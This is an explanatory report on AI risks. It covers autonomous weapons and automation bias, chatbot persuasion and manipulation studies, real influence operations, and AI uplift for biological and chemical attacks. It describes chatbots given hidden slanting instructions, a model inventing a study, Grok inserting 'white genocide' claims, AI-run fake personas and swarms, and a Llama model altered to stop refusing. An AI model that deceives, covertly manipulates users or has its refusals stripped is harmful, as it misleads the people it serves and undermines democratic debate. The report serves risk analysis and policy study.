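Automation bias can undermine a requirement that a person approve every strike. This is people's tendency to trust a machine's suggestion over their own judgement or over evidence that contradicts it. Deferring to the machine becomes more tempting as the machine gets better. If software is right 95% of the time, an operator who approves everything is also right 95% of the time, and is seldom reminded to look harder.

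In March 2003 an American Patriot missile battery shot down a British Tornado jet that was returning to Kuwait, killing both crew members. The battery's computer had classified the jet as a missile homing in on radar, and the human in the loop agreed. The British inquiry found that the Patriot's crew had about a minute to decide, and that their training had concentrated on recognising threats rather than spotting false alarms.

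Operators may also have too little time to judge each request. If all 50 drones report a tank within the same two minutes, a single operator has 2.4 seconds for each request. Allowing 30 seconds for each would take 13 operators. *Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a policy paper from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, warns that an operator without at least a few seconds to think can become a rubber stamp. The group wants a minimum review time, with exceptions for urgent defence. A few seconds seems a very low bar, given that the Israeli officers who described the Lavender system reported spending about 20 seconds on each name and still confirming little besides the target's sex.

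More time doesn't help much if the operator sees only the information that misled the software. To check the software properly, the operator needs some independent information, such as a second sensor's reading or a report from nearby troops, and must be able to refuse without having to justify the delay. The December draft asked states only to prevent and reduce automation bias "as much as possible". Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026) proposes making the requirements in that part of the draft legally binding.

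A human approval step can also be temporary. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* describes the American company Anduril's Altius drones, which can reportedly carry out an entire mission by themselves. In a 2023 interview, however, the company's chief executive described an operator making the final decision on each target. The Altius is therefore semi-autonomous largely because of its design settings and operating procedure, which a military under pressure can change quickly.

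### The arguments for a ban, and the replies

About 30 countries and 165 non-governmental organisations have called for a ban on lethal autonomous weapons, according to the Congressional Research Service. They make at least five arguments, each of which an opponent would have to answer separately.

The most common argument for a ban is that autonomous weapons will carry out some attacks that violate the law of war. Lawful attacks depend on judgements about context, such as whether a soldier is surrendering or whether the expected civilian deaths would be excessive. Machines can't reliably make these judgements, and once an autonomous weapon is on its way, no person makes them either. In a 2018 paper, the US government replied that automated identification and tracking can let weapons hit military targets more accurately and with less harm to civilians. Human accuracy is also a low standard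 to beat, since soldiers shoot at the wrong target when they are tired, frightened or angry.

This reply has some merit, but accuracy can mean hitting the chosen target or choosing the right one. A drone that precisely hits the wrong house is accurate only in the first sense. Horowitz himself finds autonomous weapons much easier to imagine against ships and aircraft than against individual people, and thinks an autonomous tank would be among the hardest to build and test. His rule of thumb is that they work better on "cleaner" battlefields. The premise about machines is therefore plausible in a city and doubtful at sea, so the argument supports limits on where and against which targets armies use these weapons, but not a ban on all of them.

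Autonomous weapons might also leave nobody to convict for an unlawful killing. A war crimes conviction normally requires showing what the accused intended or knew. The commander chose only a category of targets, the programmer wrote the code years earlier, and no court can punish a drone. For this reason, Panama told the Geneva talks that human control is necessary for determining who is legally responsible. ThePrint reports that Russia and the United States consider existing law sufficient. That law places duties on states and people, and the December draft stated that they cannot transfer responsibility to machines. A commander who launches drones without being able to foresee and limit their effects breaks the law at launch, whatever the drones then hit.

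This works for a reckless commander, but less well in a case that Just Security describes. A brigade sends a drone swarm against a particular tank formation that scouts saw 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to hide, and the swarm searches for them one by one. If it then attacks unlawfully, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the formation as a target is responsible. Still, courts also fail to convict anyone when a pilot makes an honest mistake, and a state can owe compensation even if no individual is guilty. Autonomy widens the existing gap in accountability. Short missions in small areas narrow it, because the commander can foresee more of what will happen.

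The argument from dignity applies even to a machine that never makes mistakes. It holds that a decision to kill someone should come from a being that can understand what a human life is and could decide to spare it. Software only matches sensor data to a profile, so on this view killing by algorithm wrongs the victim even if it is lawful. One reply is that an artillery shell doesn't understand human life either, and that people in a war zone may care more about surviving than about who or what decides. Defenders of the argument can answer that a person chose where the shell would land, whereas a drone that searches for men of fighting age applies a category to each person it detects. Stop Killer Robots also cites biased targeting as a reason to ban systems that target people. Test results can't settle whether the premise about dignity is right, because that is a moral question. Even if it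 is right, it gives no reason to object to a weapon that shoots down missiles.

Autonomous weapons also let fewer people use force on a larger scale. Human soldiers are expensive, limited in number, and able to refuse an order to massacre civilians. A thousand people can fly only a thousand drones if each drone needs its own pilot, but they can send 50,000 if each person can launch 50. Cheap weapons also spread, and the ICRC warns that armed groups and terrorists may acquire or modify autonomous weapons built to attack people, as has happened with other weapons. Governments regard cheap mass production as the main attraction. The Pentagon plans to have an Autonomous Warfare Command at a first operational stage by 1 October 2027. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the command's approved mission includes "winning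 the cost exchange", which means destroying expensive enemy equipment with cheap drones.

Opponents of a ban reply that it would disarm only those who obey it. Horowitz expects American forces in the Pacific to fight without reliable communications, which would make a drone that needs a pilot useless. American officials have said that they may have to build autonomous weapons if competitors do. Cheating would be easy, since a software update can turn a piloted drone into an autonomous one. Terrorists can also assemble a crude version from civilian parts. These are serious problems for a total ban, but they are a weaker argument for having no rules. Armed groups get many of their weapons from state arsenals by capture, theft or gift, so they would have fewer drones that hunt people within reach if states never mass-produced them.

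The last argument concerns speed. Two opposing autonomous forces could react to each other within seconds, in ways neither side had tested because neither has the other's software. A small clash could grow before any leader understands what started it. Something similar happened in financial markets on 6 May 2010, when automated trading helped drive American share prices down steeply and back up within about half an hour. Stock exchanges can halt trading, but two armies have no shared authority to stop them. On the other hand, missile defence depends on this speed, and a government has less reason to retaliate for the loss of an uncrewed drone than for the death of a pilot. No known war has begun through a clash of autonomous weapons, so both sides are mostly guessing. Washington has insisted on a human in the loop only for nuclear weapons, in its 2022 policy review, which suggests that it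 takes the danger seriously where a mistake would be worst.

### The Red Cross's two rules

The ICRC does not ask for a ban on all autonomous weapons. In August 2026 it proposed two additions to the experts' draft.

The first rule would prohibit developing or using weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons", or whose target profile otherwise represents people. It would ban a drone that looks for body heat or uniforms, but not one that looks for tanks, even though an attack on a tank would probably kill the people inside. The main reason for the rule is that sensors can't reliably tell whether someone is a civilian, wounded or surrendering. The ICRC also fears that police would use such weapons. Human rights law allows force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, which a sensor can hardly check.

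The second rule would restrict autonomous weapons to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships, missiles and military radars. Under the law of war, other objects can become military objectives through their location, like a bridge on the only road to the front, or their intended purpose, like a hotel that an army is about to turn into a headquarters. They can also become military objectives through their use, as in the ICRC's example of a civilian bus that carries troops for a while. The bus looks the same to a camera with or without the troops, so a drone launched while they were aboard could strike after they had left. A tank remains a military vehicle, but its crew can still surrender, so the ICRC is right to claim only that the risk is significantly lower.

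For the commander with 50 drones, the two rules together would permit "any tank in the valley" and forbid both "any armed man" and "any vehicle carrying troops". They would also leave air defence and anti-ship weapons largely unaffected, which answers much of the complaint about military disadvantage. They would still disadvantage armies whose enemies fight from ordinary pickup trucks. A truck with a machine gun bolted to the back is arguably a military objective only because of how it is used, so an army that follows the ICRC's rule would need a person to select it as a target, while the enemy may follow no rules.

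## Large-scale social manipulation

Campaigners, advertisers and preachers try to change people's beliefs every day, and hardly anyone calls it misuse. A chatbot can do the same in millions of conversations at once. Whether that counts as misuse depends largely on how it persuades people. How much it matters depends on how many people the chatbot reaches and how long they stay convinced, which researchers have only recently begun to measure.

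### Persuasion, manipulation and deception

Persuasion means changing people's minds by giving them reasons they can weigh. Manipulation means influencing people by deceiving them or bypassing their judgement, for instance by exploiting a moment of panic. Deception, one form of manipulation, means deliberately causing a false belief. An influence operation is an organised, usually covert campaign to change what a population believes or does. Anthropic describes the typical methods of these campaigns as "fake personas, fabricated content, or deceptive amplification". Experimenters use "persuasion" more loosely, for any change of opinion regardless of its cause, so a chatbot that scores well in their studies may be manipulative.

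Suppose a charity runs a chatbot that tells users at the start that its purpose is to win their support for a higher minimum wage. If everything it tells them is true, this is persuasion. The chatbot may present only the facts that support a higher minimum wage, but a barrister is selective too, and users who know the chatbot's purpose can allow for that. It is less clear that this is persuasion if the chatbot delivers the facts faster than anyone can weigh them.

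Suppose the same chatbot is just as open about its aim but cites a study that doesn't exist. This is deception, because knowing the chatbot's aim doesn't help users spot the fake study. It is misuse if the charity asked for invented evidence, or knew about it and carried on. If the model made the study up and nobody at the charity noticed, it is closer to an accident.

The third chatbot is a general assistant that people ask about budgets and job applications. Its owner has secretly told it to work in arguments for a policy. Even if every sentence is true, this is also manipulation, because users think they are getting neutral help and are less skeptical than they would be of an advocate. Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, may be a clumsy example. In May 2025 it began inserting claims about a "white genocide" in South Africa into conversations about baseball and sinus treatments.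 An unintended slant, such as one a model picked up from its training data, is bias but not misuse.

### Chatbots against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is the most demanding test of open argument so far. It covers four experiments, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI model, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated their agreement again. A control group chatted about something non-political. The effect is the difference from the control group, in points on the scale.

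| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Randomly chosen online workers | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament with 1,154 entrants | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |

The researchers gave the human debaters several advantages. The debaters chose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. Before the second round, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have written at any point in their old conversations. This coaching made them wordier but not measurably more persuasive. None of the 275 people who argued in the first two experiments had an estimated effect as large as the AI average.

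The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. Its replies averaged 294 words and appeared almost at once, while a debater took 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared, and it made about 12 checkable factual claims per conversation instead of about 37. Across all the groups, human and AI, the number of claims closely predicted the effect, while their accuracy mattered little. Whether participants thought their partner had "lied or made things up" was almost unrelated to how much of what they had read was false (a correlation of 0.05). So people can't be relied on to catch the second of the three chatbots above, even when they know it is trying to persuade them.

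In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Compared with the control group, canvassers from a firm that had raised money for this charity for seven years increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, and the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. The decision involved real money but only a small amount, so the result may not carry over to a monthly pledge.

Most of the change in opinion didn't last. Hackenburg and colleagues questioned 2,782 participants again five to ten months later. Among them, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. The effect on donations had also disappeared when the researchers offered participants another chance to give about four and a half months later.

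### What makes a chatbot persuasive

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested what makes AI persuasive, using 76,977 participants, 19 models and 707 political issues. Two cheaper methods mattered more than model size or tailoring messages to each reader, which many people had expected to be the source of danger. Post-training, which is further training after a model has learned language, raised persuasiveness by up to 51% when it aimed at persuasion. A well-chosen prompt raised it by up to 27%. These are relative gains, so a model that moved people by 10 points might move them by 15 after post-training.

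The researchers also checked 466,769 of the models' claims and found that the methods that made models more persuasive made them less accurate. A campaign that trains a model only to persuade may therefore unintentionally make it less accurate. And since model size isn't decisive, a group that can't afford the largest models could probably achieve much of the same persuasive effect by retraining a smaller open-weight one.

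The evidence on tailoring messages to individuals is mixed. Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) found in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4* that GPT-4 did better in debates when it had a few facts about its opponent, such as age and political affiliation. But Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI* that neither tailored nor interactive messages were clearly more persuasive than a single generic message.

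Chatbots can also affect views of candidates, which tend to be harder to change than views of obscure policies. PsyPost reports that in a study by Lin and colleagues, published in *Nature* in December 2025, a conversation of about six minutes moved support for American presidential candidates by up to nearly four points on a 100-point scale. Trump supporters who talked with a pro-Harris chatbot moved further than Harris supporters who talked with a pro-Trump one. In Canada and Poland the shifts were around ten points, according to Brewminate. *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* (Chen, Kalla and Le, 2026) compared seven leading models with standard campaign advertisements in experiments with 19,145 people. The models were more persuasive than the advertisements, and Anthropic's Claude models were the most persuasive.

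### Eight weeks of covert argument

In all these studies, researchers recruited participants and showed them the argument. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla, 2026) tested the third kind of chatbot, the assistant with a hidden agenda, in conditions closer to ordinary use.

Researchers gave registered voters in California, Florida and South Dakota a chatbot much like ChatGPT and four weeks to get used to it. They then randomly assigned 3,160 of the voters to three groups for eight weeks. In one group, hidden instructions told the chatbot to argue against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The other two groups used an unmodified chatbot. At the end, each person in one of those two groups had a single conversation with a chatbot that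 openly argued against their view.

Eight weeks of covert argument moved support for a basic income of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point in the intended direction, while the single open conversation moved it by 21 points. The 1-point shift could easily be chance, since its 95% confidence interval runs from −1.6 to 3.7. On a more sensitive index of three questions, covert argument produced a shift of 0.034 standard deviations (a measure of how much people's answers vary), barely distinguishable from zero, and the open conversation produced a shift of 0.36.

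The chatbot had few opportunities to raise basic income covertly, which explains part of the gap. The researchers had chosen the subject because it connects with everyday topics such as jobs and money, but after five weeks only a third of the covert group had come across it. The researchers then added economic news and suggested topics to everyone's home screen, yet 40% of the covert group never saw a mention. When the chatbot did raise the subject, it typically spent 54 words on it, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Even among people who received the covert argument, the estimated effect was 0.068 standard deviations, less than a fifth of that of the open conversation.

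Timing probably explains some of the rest of the gap. The researchers measured the effect of the open conversation immediately afterwards, whereas weeks could pass between a covert mention and the final survey. Covert argument had a larger effect, 0.099 standard deviations, among people whose chats had offered an opening for it in the last 24 hours, although Velez and colleagues warn against treating this as causal. Nobody later measured how much of the 21 points lasted. If the effect faded as it did after the British conversations, the gap would be much smaller some months later.

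Members of the covert group also rated the chatbot slightly more biased and were slightly less willing to keep using it or recommend it, by 0.12 to 0.14 points on five-point scales. A company that pushed users harder would probably change more minds but also lose more customers.

A determined owner could do more than this experiment did. The researchers changed only the chatbot's instructions and didn't train it to persuade. They also covered only one issue. An owner could tilt answers on hundreds, although that would give outsiders more chances to notice.

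### From a paid conversation to an electorate

In a paid experiment, researchers show participants an argument that nobody rebuts, whereas voters in an election have to come across the argument, pay attention to it and still believe it after the other side has replied. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) therefore includes both a "receive" and an "accept" step when it compares the cost of persuading voters by chatbot with that of ordinary campaigning. *The Hidden Costs of AI-Mediated Political Outreach* (Jungherr and Rauchfleisch, 2026) adds that experiments with forced exposure leave out whether people regard such outreach as legitimate.

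Few people start political conversations with chatbots on their own. In the last week of September 2026, about six weeks before the US midterm elections, only 0.51% of American conversations with Claude were about elections or voting, and 0.01% asked for a voting recommendation, according to Anthropic data cited by Velez and colleagues. Opponents can also make a chatbot less persuasive without refuting its arguments. In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) had ChatGPT try to talk people out of economic misconceptions and found that it was less persuasive when people saw it as politically biased.

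The steps multiply. Let *r* be the share of voters who come across a chatbot, *a* the share of those who stay for a real conversation, *e* the immediate effect, *k* the share of the effect that lasts until polling day and *c* the share of the remainder that the other side wins back. Then

shift in the whole electorate = *r* × *a* × *e* × *k* × (1 − *c*).

This example uses the 21-point effect from Velez and colleagues' experiment, and all the other numbers are invented. In a referendum with 10 million voters, a campaign gets 5% of them to open its chatbot, and 40% of those stay for a full conversation, which makes 200,000 people. At 21 points, 42,000 of them change sides. If half of the effect fades, 21,000 remain, and if the other campaign wins back a third of those, 14,000 remain. The 21-point effect in the experiment has become a shift of 0.14 points in the referendum. That changes the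 margin by 28,000 votes, which would decide the result only if the referendum were extremely close.

Suppose instead that the owner of a popular assistant gives it secret instructions, and that half of all voters use it. The measured effect of 1 point already allows for inattention and some fading, because it averages over everyone in the covert group, including people who never saw the argument. One per cent of those 5 million voters is 50,000 votes, or about 33,000 after the other side wins back a third. The weaker method moves more than twice as many votes because it reaches 25 times as many people.

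This second estimate is fragile. Across the confidence interval, the result before any counter-campaign ranges from a loss of 80,000 votes to a gain of 185,000. The researchers also paid participants to have at least ten conversations a week, and they expect smaller effects on a divisive issue or in a prominent election. Still, a tiny effect per person could add up to many votes when one company reaches half the country.

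### Covert campaigns so far

Public evidence about real influence operations comes mostly from AI developers, who can see what their own users ask for, and from academics who study the accounts involved. Neither can easily measure whether an operation changed anyone's mind, so they usually report reach, meaning whether real people saw, shared or answered the posts.

The early campaigns did poorly by that measure. In May 2024 OpenAI reported that it had stopped five operations from Russia, China, Iran and Israel. On a six-step scale of impact, it rated none above the second step, which describes campaigns that post on several platforms without reaching a real audience. OpenAI later observed in *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) that such groups typically combine AI with ordinary websites and social media accounts, and seldom work on a single platform.

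One case in that report is better evidence of the scale of a state's effort than of its success. A user associated with Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan an online campaign to discredit Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Refused to Help Chinese Influence Operations* (2026). The user also asked it to edit status reports on a wider set of covert operations against critics at home and abroad. From these reports, OpenAI concluded that the effort was "large-scale, resource-intensive and sustained". The language model was at most one tool in an operation with a large staff.

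Other operators have used a model to run their accounts. Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) covers an "influence-as-a-service" business that Anthropic described in April 2025. The business used Claude to write for more than 100 fake political personas and to decide when each should comment on, like or share other people's posts. The accounts interacted with tens of thousands of real ones, but no post went viral. Influence operations were still among the seven kinds of harm in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), which covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026.

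Outside researchers have found similar networks. In 2024 a team at Clemson University identified 686 accounts on X that used language models to reply to political posts, mostly in support of Donald Trump and other Republicans. The accounts had posted more than 130,000 times that year, but most had few followers. In 2025, Wack and colleagues reported in *PNAS Nexus* on a website with Russian links that posed as an American news outlet. After the site started using a language model, it published more articles on a wider range of subjects, and survey respondents found its articles about as persuasive as before.

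Ordinary users may be poor at spotting such accounts. Over several months in 2024 and 2025, researchers at the University of Zurich ran AI accounts on a Reddit forum where people invite others to change their views. The accounts posted more than 1,700 comments, some in the voice of invented people such as a trauma counsellor. The forum's members learned of the experiment only when the researchers told the moderators. After an outcry over the lack of consent, the researchers decided not to publish their results.

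### Cheaper propaganda or a new problem

One reading of these cases is that AI mainly makes propaganda cheaper. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an operation wants 100,000 individually written replies. At three minutes each, people need 5,000 hours, which costs $25,000 at $5 an hour. A model that writes 300 tokens (word fragments) per reply at $10 per million tokens does it for $300. But the operation also needs accounts that look real, phone numbers to register them and people to manage them. If those cost $50,000 either way, AI cuts the total from $75,000 to $50,300, or by about a third. That saving is useful, but a shortage of text was never the main obstacle, since troll farms already produced more posts than people wanted to read.

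*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder et al., *Science*, 2026) sets out the opposing view, that coordinated agents change the problem itself. An agent can keep up one identity for months, remember whom it has talked to and adjust its messages to the response, while hundreds of others do the same towards a shared goal. People judge an opinion partly by how many others seem to hold it, so a swarm could work by faking a majority, without winning any arguments. For example, 300 accounts could join local parents' groups, chat about football and school meals all winter, and then all express distrust of the same vaccine in spring.

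The experiments on one-to-one conversation don't test this mechanism. In the formula above, a swarm would increase the number of people reached. It could also make the other side's replies less effective, because a parent who reads a correction would see dozens of apparent neighbours reject it. A swarm would also be harder to find. Investigators often catch fake networks because the accounts post identical text or post at the same moment, and agents that write and act separately would do neither.

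The view that AI only cuts costs fits the known cases better, but it is a weak basis for predicting the next few years. Nobody has publicly documented a swarm that shifted opinion in a real community, but investigators mostly know about the operations they caught, and these tend to be the careless ones. The technical obstacles are also shrinking. Before releasing two models in 2026, Anthropic tested for the first time whether a model could plan and run a whole influence campaign without human prompting.

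### Manipulation in company frameworks and EU law

OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all cover manipulation somewhere in their safety frameworks, and all treat it more loosely than biological or cyber risks.

Google comes closest to a real threshold. Its exploratory level applies to a model that can "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts", where severe harm could reasonably result. It recommends protecting such a model's weights against theft about as strongly as at its biological and cyber thresholds. It advises against more burdensome security because manipulation causes harm more slowly and society can build defences against it. To assess models, Google DeepMind (2026) measures both efficacy, or how well a model manipulates people, and propensity, or how often it tries. Neither measure directly shows whether the harm would be severe.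 For example, a model that shifts strangers' views by 13 points in 15 minutes is clearly effective, but the effect mostly wears off and few people would have the conversation without being paid.

When OpenAI dropped persuasion from its thresholds in April 2025, Fortune (2025) quoted Shyam Krishna of the research institute RAND Europe, who thought the company might now treat it as an issue for society and regulators. The "harmful manipulation" category in OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers influence operations and election interference. The framework has capability tiers for cyberattacks, for chemical, biological and nuclear weapons, and for loss of control, but not for manipulation. OpenAI argues that monitoring after release may deal with manipulation better than tests before release. The framework's general definition of severe harm also fits manipulation poorly, because its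 examples are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage from a single incident, and a rigged election might cause neither.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* does not cover manipulation, but the company assesses it under a separate Frontier Compliance Framework from December 2025. Anthropic says it uses this framework to comply with a Californian law and other regulation. The *Responsible Scaling Policy* is voluntary and is meant to express what the company considers best practice, so Anthropic seems to assess manipulation mainly because regulators ask for it.

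Much of that pressure comes from the European Union. Its *Code of Practice* (2025) helps developers of general-purpose models show that they comply with the AI Act, and it lists harmful manipulation as one of four risks that makers of the most capable models must assess. OpenAI has tiers for the other three.

Since February 2025, Article 5 of the AI Act has also prohibited AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. The ban applies only if the technique noticeably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, materially distorts their behaviour, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have taken, and causes or is reasonably likely to cause significant harm. The distortion can be the system's aim or its effect. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

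The charity's truthful chatbot is clearly legal under this article. The one that cites an invented study uses a deceptive technique if the charity knows about it, but a prosecutor would still have to show significant harm, and it is unclear whether a changed opinion about the minimum wage qualifies. The secretly slanted assistant seems to be what the ban is meant to stop, but if its effect is as weak as that of the assistant in the American experiment, its owner could argue that it barely impaired anyone's decisions. The article covers harm to groups as well as individuals, so a regulator might reply that a small influence on millions of voters adds up to significant harm. Courts have not yet settled this. The Act also exempts systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, which may cover some of the most capable operators.

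### When every message is harmless

An influence operation can consist entirely of requests that any provider would grant, whereas a request for a nerve agent is dangerous in itself. Suppose a user asks for 60 words in the voice of a retired nurse who fears that her local hospital will close. A drama teacher might want that, and so might a real nurse who struggles to write. The text becomes part of an influence operation when someone posts it under a false name, next to 200 similar comments from other invented people. The harm comes from the false identities and the number of comments, neither of which appears in the model's input.

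Refusal training works best when users reveal their purpose, as the Chinese official did when he asked for a plan to discredit a foreign leader. But editing a status report is ordinary office work, and a model that refused to do it would be useless to most offices. Models sometimes comply even in tests built to look suspicious. Anthropic simulated long conversations in which a user applies the tactics of an influence operation step by step. Its model Sonnet 4.6 responded appropriately in 90% of them and Opus 4.7 in 94%, but an operator who fails can try again.

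Classifiers have the same difficulty, and it is worse because real operations are rare. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a provider receives a million requests for short political texts a day, and 1,000 of them belong to an influence operation. A classifier that catches 90% of those and wrongly flags 1% of the rest would flag 900 of the operation's requests and 9,990 others. Only about one flag in twelve would be correct, and most of the people it stopped would be citizens writing about politics. The 90% figure is generous, because an operation's request can match an ordinary user's word for word.

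A manipulation campaign becomes visible only across many messages, for example when one account writes as forty different people, all replying to the same politician. AI providers therefore rely mostly on monitoring accounts and banning those that break the rules. But an operator can spread the work over several accounts and providers. Each provider sees only the requests it receives and the social network sees only the posts, so they have to share information to connect the two.

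None of this stops a provider from slanting its own assistant, because the provider runs the guardrails. Outsiders have a better chance of detecting the slant because, as Velez and colleagues point out, covert persuasion has to show up in the answers. Auditors can ask a chatbot the same questions every week and look for a sudden change. This would catch a new slant on a prominent issue fairly easily, but it would work less well if the assistant slants its answers only for certain users or has had the same slant since its release.

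Operators can also avoid providers altogether. The network the Clemson team found seems to have started with OpenAI's models and later switched to a version of Meta's open-weight model Llama 3 that had been altered to stop refusing requests.

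## Biological, chemical and cyber attacks

A single answer from an AI model about biology, chemistry or computer security can be dangerous in itself, so companies test their models for dangerous abilities in these fields before release. An AI agent can carry out an entire cyberattack because hacking requires only a computer, but a biological or chemical attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as advice.

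### From intention to attack

Even a well-equipped group can fail at any of several stages between deciding on an attack and carrying it out. The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo had money, laboratories and trained scientists, but when it released anthrax bacteria in Tokyo in 1993, it caused no known illness. Its nerve gas attack on the city's underground two years later killed more than a dozen people.

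| Stage | What it mostly takes |
|---|---|
| Choosing an agent and making a plan | Knowledge |
| Getting materials, equipment and a place to work | Materials, money and organisation |
| Making the agent | Hands-on skill, and knowledge to work out what went wrong |
| Making enough of it and keeping it effective | Hands-on skill and equipment |
| Delivering it | Knowledge, skill and organisation |
| Avoiding discovery throughout | Organisation |

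A language model helps most by providing information. It can also explain laboratory techniques, but people learn much of that work by doing it or watching someone else. Researchers call skills learned this way, such as judging by eye whether cells are healthy, tacit knowledge.

An attacker has to get through every stage, so the chances multiply. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a group has a 50% chance of making a sound plan, 20% of getting the materials, 10% of making the agent and 20% of delivering it. Its overall chance is 0.2%, or 1 in 500. A model that raises the planning stage to 90% and the making stage to 14% raises the overall chance to about 0.5%, or 1 in 200. The group is then two and a half times as likely to succeed but will still almost certainly fail. A perfect plan alone would only have doubled its chance, because the other stages would be just as hard as before.

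Chemical and biological weapons also differ in how far the harm can spread. A chemical agent hurts only the people it reaches, so a larger attack requires making and moving more of it. Because a contagious pathogen multiplies on its own, a small group could, in the worst case, do far more harm with a biological weapon than with a chemical one.

### How researchers measure uplift

The easiest way to test a model is with a set of questions. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that leading models already outperform experts on several biology question sets. But experts wrote those questions, in technical language. A beginner may not know what to ask and may not notice a wrong answer, so a high score is better evidence of what the model knows than of what a beginner could do with it.

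In expert red-teaming, specialists try to get dangerous help out of a model, or plan a project with it and have other experts grade the plan. This comes closer to real use, but few people are qualified to do it, and the grades are subjective. When Anthropic assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 in 2026, only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

Randomised trials measure uplift most directly, by comparing people with and without access to a model. Most such trials in biology have tested written plans, because laboratory work is slow and expensive. The earlier hands-on studies had ten participants or fewer, or covered only short tasks.

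Companies combine these methods. Anthropic's *System card* for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) covers red-teaming, several sets of virology questions, and trials on acquiring biological weapons. After these tests, Anthropic could not rule out that Opus 4 gave dangerous uplift, so it released the model under stricter safeguards. Beginners used Opus 4, among other models, in the largest laboratory trial so far.

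### Beginners in a real laboratory

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people around Boston, mostly undergraduates, who had little or no laboratory experience. In the summer of 2025 they worked alone in a real laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. The researchers randomly assigned 77 of them to use the leading models of Anthropic, Google and OpenAI as well as the internet, and the other 76 to use only the internet. The models ran without safety classifiers.

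The tasks together resembled making a virus from its known genetic sequence, but the virus produced was harmless. The main measure was how many people completed all three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four people with AI (5.2%) and five without it (6.6%) did so, which is no significant difference.

The AI group did somewhat better on smaller measures. In that group, 68.8% succeeded in growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, and they did so about six days earlier. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. Hong and colleagues later pooled all the tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range of 0.74 to 2.62. A value below 1 would mean that AI was a hindrance.

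The trial doesn't establish that the models were useless. The researchers chose the number of participants expecting success rates of 40.4% with AI and 18.8% without it, but so few people succeeded in either group that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The results do make a very large effect unlikely for beginners using the models of mid-2025.

These results are much weaker evidence about the models of late 2026. The AI group was held back partly by the models' mistakes, such as wrong DNA sequences and unsuitable chemicals, and newer models probably make fewer of them. Users may also have become better at asking models for help. Participants had only four hours of training with AI, and 40% of the AI group never showed a model a photograph of their work. Other obstacles may last longer. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single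 model, perhaps because a video shows how to move your hands.

The trial also left out several stages of a real attack. Participants had a fully equipped laboratory and materials, and never had to combine the separate tasks into one project, so the trial probably overstates how often a beginner without these advantages would succeed. It probably also understates what a current model adds. The trial included no chemical weapons work, and there is even less public evidence on uplift in chemistry.

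### Anthropic's two thresholds

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The lower one, CB-1, concerns known weapons and people with basic training, while CB-2 concerns new weapons and the work of top specialists.

In its September 2026 system card, a report on a model's abilities and risks, Anthropic treated Claude Opus 5.5 as having reached CB-1, as it had already done with Opus 5. This means the company applies the stronger safeguards without first proving that a beginner could build a weapon with the model's help. In November, Anthropic judged that Claude Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2. Mythos 5.2 is the same underlying model as Fable 5.2 but has looser safeguards, mainly in biology and cybersecurity.

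In June 2026 Anthropic decided that Mythos 5 had not crossed the CB-2 threshold, but called this "a much less clear judgment than for previous models". It also thought that Mythos 5 without safeguards could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

A model can do that and still fall short of CB-2 because of how Anthropic words the threshold. *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, from the policy-tracking service ConductAtlas, notes that the earlier description focused on help for moderately resourced teams with expert backing. The revised wording requires a model to stand in for world-leading specialists from start to finish. Anthropic calls the change a clarification. Mythos 5 might well have crossed the threshold under the old wording.

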